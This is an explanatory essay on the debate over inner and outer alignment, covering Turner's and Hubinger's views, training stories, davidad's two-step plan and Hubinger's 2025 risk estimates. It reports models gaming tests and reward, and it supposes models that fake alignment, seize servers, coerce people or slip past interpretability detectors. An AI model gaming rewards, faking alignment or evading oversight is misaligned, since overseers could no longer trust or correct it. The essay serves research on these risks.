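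Turner replied that only the reward the agent actually receives matters, so it is irrelevant whether the reward function has bad maxima elsewhere. Both positions require accurate rewards in the situations the agent reaches, but they differ on how much error training can tolerate.

Later experiments give each side some support. When Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained GPT-4o-mini on correct answers, it learned to game its tests more often, so rewarding the right behaviour is not always enough. In a more encouraging experiment, described in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems that pander to reward models, then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents. It developed the other traits as well, so the documents supplied the part of the goal that the later training left out.

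A reward doesn't have to describe everything the designers want, but they still need to be careful not to reward the wrong things. Anthropic found that a model which learned to game coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, so an error in the reward can affect behavior well beyond the tasks where it occurred.

### Human values as evidence

Turner's argument against exact adoption relies on how people come to have values. The brain's reward circuitry responds to sugar, for example, and strengthens whatever led to the reward. But people don't live to maximize this reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to get reward. Turner, drawing on Quintin Pope's ideas, concluded that loyalty and altruism are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward system. If he is right, a plan to eliminate inner alignment failures would rule out the only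 process known to produce human values.

He also gave a medical case of what can happen when someone does pursue reward directly. Doctors implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain and gave her a button to control the stimulation. She found the stimulation erotic as well, and over two years she came to spend whole days pressing the button. She ignored her family and often her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Complete inner alignment with the brain's reward signal would clearly be undesirable.

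These examples show that good values don't require exact adoption of an objective, but not that inner failures usually turn out well. People have very similar brains and grow up among other people, so billions of them provide far fewer than billions of independent tests of how learning produces values. We also count these values as human-compatible partly because they are our own. Turner guessed that the evidence was worth about one bit, meaning that we would be twice as likely to see it if inner failure, rather than inner alignment, is the right route to human values. Someone who began with equal odds on the two hypotheses would now give inner alignment about 33 percent, which is a modest change given how heavily the essay relies on this argument.

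Turner also thought that a model could be safe with only some of the right values. A system that cared about people and paperclips would protect people as well as make paperclips. But he acknowledged that a weak value might not last. A person who avoids spiders may decide that the fear is silly and get rid of it with therapy, and a capable system might similarly remove a weak concern for people. Whether partial success is enough therefore depends on how the system revises its own values, which nobody knows how to predict.

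Another reader of the essay agreed that robust grading is extremely hard and that the loss doesn't determine what the model will value, but concluded that this makes alignment harder, because designers who can't set a model's goal by choosing its objective have even less control over what they get. This reply seems fair. A safe objective and a model that had adopted it exactly would give designers an argument that the model was safe. Without that argument, they need to predict how rewards turn into values. Turner called this the bottleneck and doubted that a precise theory would arrive in time. He argued well that the two-step plan demands more than necessary, but was less convincing that the remaining work is easier.

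### The one-year test

Turner said he would become more pessimistic about his own approach if, within about a year, he didn't have experimentally confirmed insights that wouldn't have happened without the chisel view. That deadline passed around December 2023, and a reader later asked him in the comments what he thought.

The experiment with correct answers is a good candidate for such an insight, since it found an effect that someone looking only at the labels would not have expected. But it appeared in 2025, after the deadline, and imitation of the written reasoning would also explain the effect without the chisel view. The follow-up work on training prompts is more useful in practice, but it missed the deadline too.

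Turner's condition is hard to judge because it depends on what researchers would have discovered if they had thought differently. For example, Tan and colleagues' explanation of their results with prompts is similar to the chisel view, but someone could have reached it from ordinary machine learning. The later results suggest that the chisel view is productive, but they don't establish that it met Turner's condition.

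### A looser definition and training stories

Hubinger gave Turner a definition of outer alignment that avoids much of the criticism. Under it, training should aim for a model with the goal that the reward function describes, and the reward function doesn't have to be safe to maximize. Turner imagined training a robot in mazes that each end at a gold coin, while he watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the robot appears to reach the coin honestly. A clever robot could fool him by replacing the window with a screen, so his judgement is not safe to maximize. But if training produces a robot whose goal is simply to get gold coins, it doesn't matter that he could be fooled.

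Hubinger accepted this in principle, though he expected that designers would in practice need more rewards to rule out other goals, such as collecting silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Turner disagreed with this version much less. But it makes it harder to sort failures into outer and inner. The rewards in the mazes fit "reach any metal disc" as well as "reach gold coins", so the rewards alone don't settle which goal the reward function describes. That depends on what the designers had in mind, and two designers could press the button in the same situations with different goals in mind.

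Hubinger has also proposed replacing the split with training stories, which Turner's essay quotes with approval. A training story consists of a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the model the designers hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that model instead of something else. Hubinger thought the biggest mistake he and his coauthors made with the original terms was taking the two-step plan for granted.

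In the CoinRun case, the training goal would be an agent that recognizes the coin and moves towards it, and the rationale would be that only the coin gives a reward. Anyone who wrote this down and asked what else would earn the same reward might have noticed that running to the right would too. The designers could then have moved the coin without having to decide whether its position was part of the specification. Training stories also suit pretraining better than the split does, because the training goal can be a model that predicts text well without pursuing low prediction error.

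A story can sound convincing and still be wrong. A mechanistic description also requires designers to know what kind of internal process they want and to be able to check whether they got it. They might write, for example, that a coding assistant should treat failed tests as evidence of faulty code. But its behaviour on ordinary tasks won't show whether it does this or fixes code only when it expects someone to check. The method helps designers state their assumptions before training, but they still need experiments to test them.

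### Keeping two steps but changing them

davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, kept a two-step plan but removed the requirement that the model internalize anything. He credited the division to Wentworth. The designers first find a function J that scores whole policies, such that every nearly optimal policy is desirable. Then they find a policy that is nearly optimal under J. It follows that this policy is desirable, whatever goals it has.

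He argued that the usual version of inner alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A computer simulation of an ethical person could be safe even though it would contain many goals besides J. A system that had adopted the right objective could still kill everyone by mistake, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere because it is corrosive and forgetting that people breathe it.

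Here J scores a policy on everything it would do, including in situations that never occur in training. A deceptive policy that would do harm after deployment therefore gets a low score without anyone having to examine its motives. This removes one ambiguity in the split, because J is defined for every situation. Writing such a function would be much harder than stipulating it.

The words "nearly optimal" also matter a great deal. Suppose J averages the scores of possible histories, a catastrophe scores −M, and no other history scores more than 1. Let v be the best average score that any policy can achieve, and let the trained policy come within ε of it. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is p, then

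v − ε ≤ J(π) ≤ 1 − p(1 + M)

and so

p ≤ (1 − v + ε) / (1 + M)

With v at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, a catastrophe score of zero guarantees only that p is at most 11 percent. If a catastrophe scores −1,000, the limit falls to about 0.011 percent. But even a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe then lowers the average score by about 0.01, so the designers have to rule out very rare events to know that the policy is close enough to the best. The larger penalty makes the specification safer by making the learning problem harder. Researchers therefore can't settle either step, specification or learning, without knowing how well they can do the other.

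Erik Jenner, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion that J also depends on a model of the world. A policy that could tell this model from reality might behave well in the model and badly outside it. davidad replied that the gap between the model and reality limits the danger. Roughly, if the model's probability for every event is within 1 percentage point of the true probability, the gap adds at most 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster.

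That holds if the 1 percent covers the whole history that the policy would produce. Small errors at each step can accumulate, so if the model is wrong by up to 0.01 percentage points at each of 10,000 steps, the limit on the total error rises to about 63 percentage points. Jenner thought it hopelessly intractable to define the environment robustly enough. davidad was unusually optimistic about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, and about learning models of the world that people can understand. His plan uses the two-step idea coherently, but it would require a formal model of the world that ordinary language-model training doesn't have.

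### Threats and requirements

A contributor to the discussion of *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* separated two uses of the terms that people often mix up. The terms can name threat models, which are descriptions of how things could go wrong, or they can name requirements of a particular plan. A team can take a threat seriously without adopting the matching requirement. AI control, for example, uses monitoring and restrictions to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage, so it addresses the threat of inner misalignment without solving inner alignment.

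The same contributor gave an unusual description of the outer threat, which covers cases where bad feedback produced a misaligned system, even if the overseers would have recognized the eventual catastrophe as bad. Suppose reviewers approve faulty code for months, which teaches the model to deceive people, and it later seizes a company's servers. Ngo's re-scoring definition makes this an inner failure, because the reviewers would give the seizure a low reward. The contributor's description makes it part of the outer threat, because the bad feedback helped to cause it.

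The contributor thought that when outer alignment is a requirement, feedback only has to be good enough for the system that training produces. This answers part of Turner's objection, since the grader doesn't have to withstand every possible optimizer. The overseers could also use the system to improve their judgement. A method for eliciting latent knowledge might reveal everything the system knows about its plans, which would be enough to judge it even if another system could have fooled them. The requirement is still hard to meet, because the method has to work on a system that may be trying to defeat it.

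The post suggests deciding in advance what the reward function has to handle and what is left to the rest of training. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy questions. If the reward only has to judge answers, then the reward was correct and the model generalized badly. If it has to cover everything a general-purpose system might do, it should have penalized kidnapping.

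A team can use this proposal in ordinary planning. If it relies on the reward to prevent coercion, the grader must be able to recognize coercion, and training must include situations where coercion is possible. If it relies on generalization instead, it has to test whether a model trained without feedback about coercion avoids it. The labels are then useful because the team has agreed on what they mean, although another team could reasonably divide the work differently.

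### How Anthropic's researchers use the terms now

Hubinger still organizes his account of alignment around the terms "outer" and "inner", but no longer around the original plan. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in November 2025 from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he equates outer alignment with overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He does so because people can find and fix a problem when they can read a record of what a model did and judge it directly, but they lose a reliable standard once the work is too complex for them to understand. He thought this hadn't happened yet. Some records were so long that reviewers needed another model's help, but the work in them was not fundamentally beyond human understanding.

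This is narrower than the usual meaning of outer alignment. The agent in CoastRunners had a bad reward, but anyone who watched it could see it going in circles. Hubinger considers that the easy part of the problem. The Hugging Face incident, eight months later, mostly fits his description too. The agents produced far more messages than one person could comfortably review, but many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task.

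In the same document, inner alignment means making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that people can expect it to behave well where they can't check. Hubinger thought developers had already encountered this problem, but only in an easy form, because the misalignment had often been visible in the models' written reasoning. He reported his early 2024 estimates of the chance that each of three sources of inner misalignment would be catastrophic.

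| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Met so far only in an easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and not yet really met |

Hubinger is concerned about long tasks because they can reward a model for gaining resources and influence. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business and rewards it for profit over several years. A model with some other long-term goal would benefit from pretending to be aligned, and once it does, rewards based on results put no further pressure on that goal. Hubinger calls this an inner alignment problem. But the reward for profit also favours seeking power, so someone else could reasonably call it an outer alignment problem.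 His headings are useful for keeping track of reasons for concern, but a problem he places under one heading may have causes of both kinds.

His research agenda doesn't divide neatly into outer and inner alignment either. Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems they can't check unaided, belongs with outer alignment in his sense. Research that predicts how models will generalize belongs with inner alignment. But interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could improve both the feedback during training and the tests afterwards. He also wants researchers to build model organisms, which are models with deliberate faults, so that they can test methods on known problems. The agenda also includes AI control as a second line of defence in case alignment fails.

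Hubinger sees interpretability as a way to keep checking models when their behaviour is no longer informative. A more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned in a test without necessarily being better at keeping the pretence out of its thoughts. This is promising, but davidad had warned in 2022 that if a detector for signs of misalignment inside the model is used to guide training, training may find another model that behaves in exactly the same way without showing those signs. A team that uses the detector should therefore keep some checks out of training. It can again make this decision without classing the work as outer or inner.

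These researchers all worry that developers can infer little about more capable systems from the present evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as saying that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees in the same article that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans. Developers therefore can't yet learn from experience whether good oversight throughout training would be enough, or whether the model would still generalize badly.
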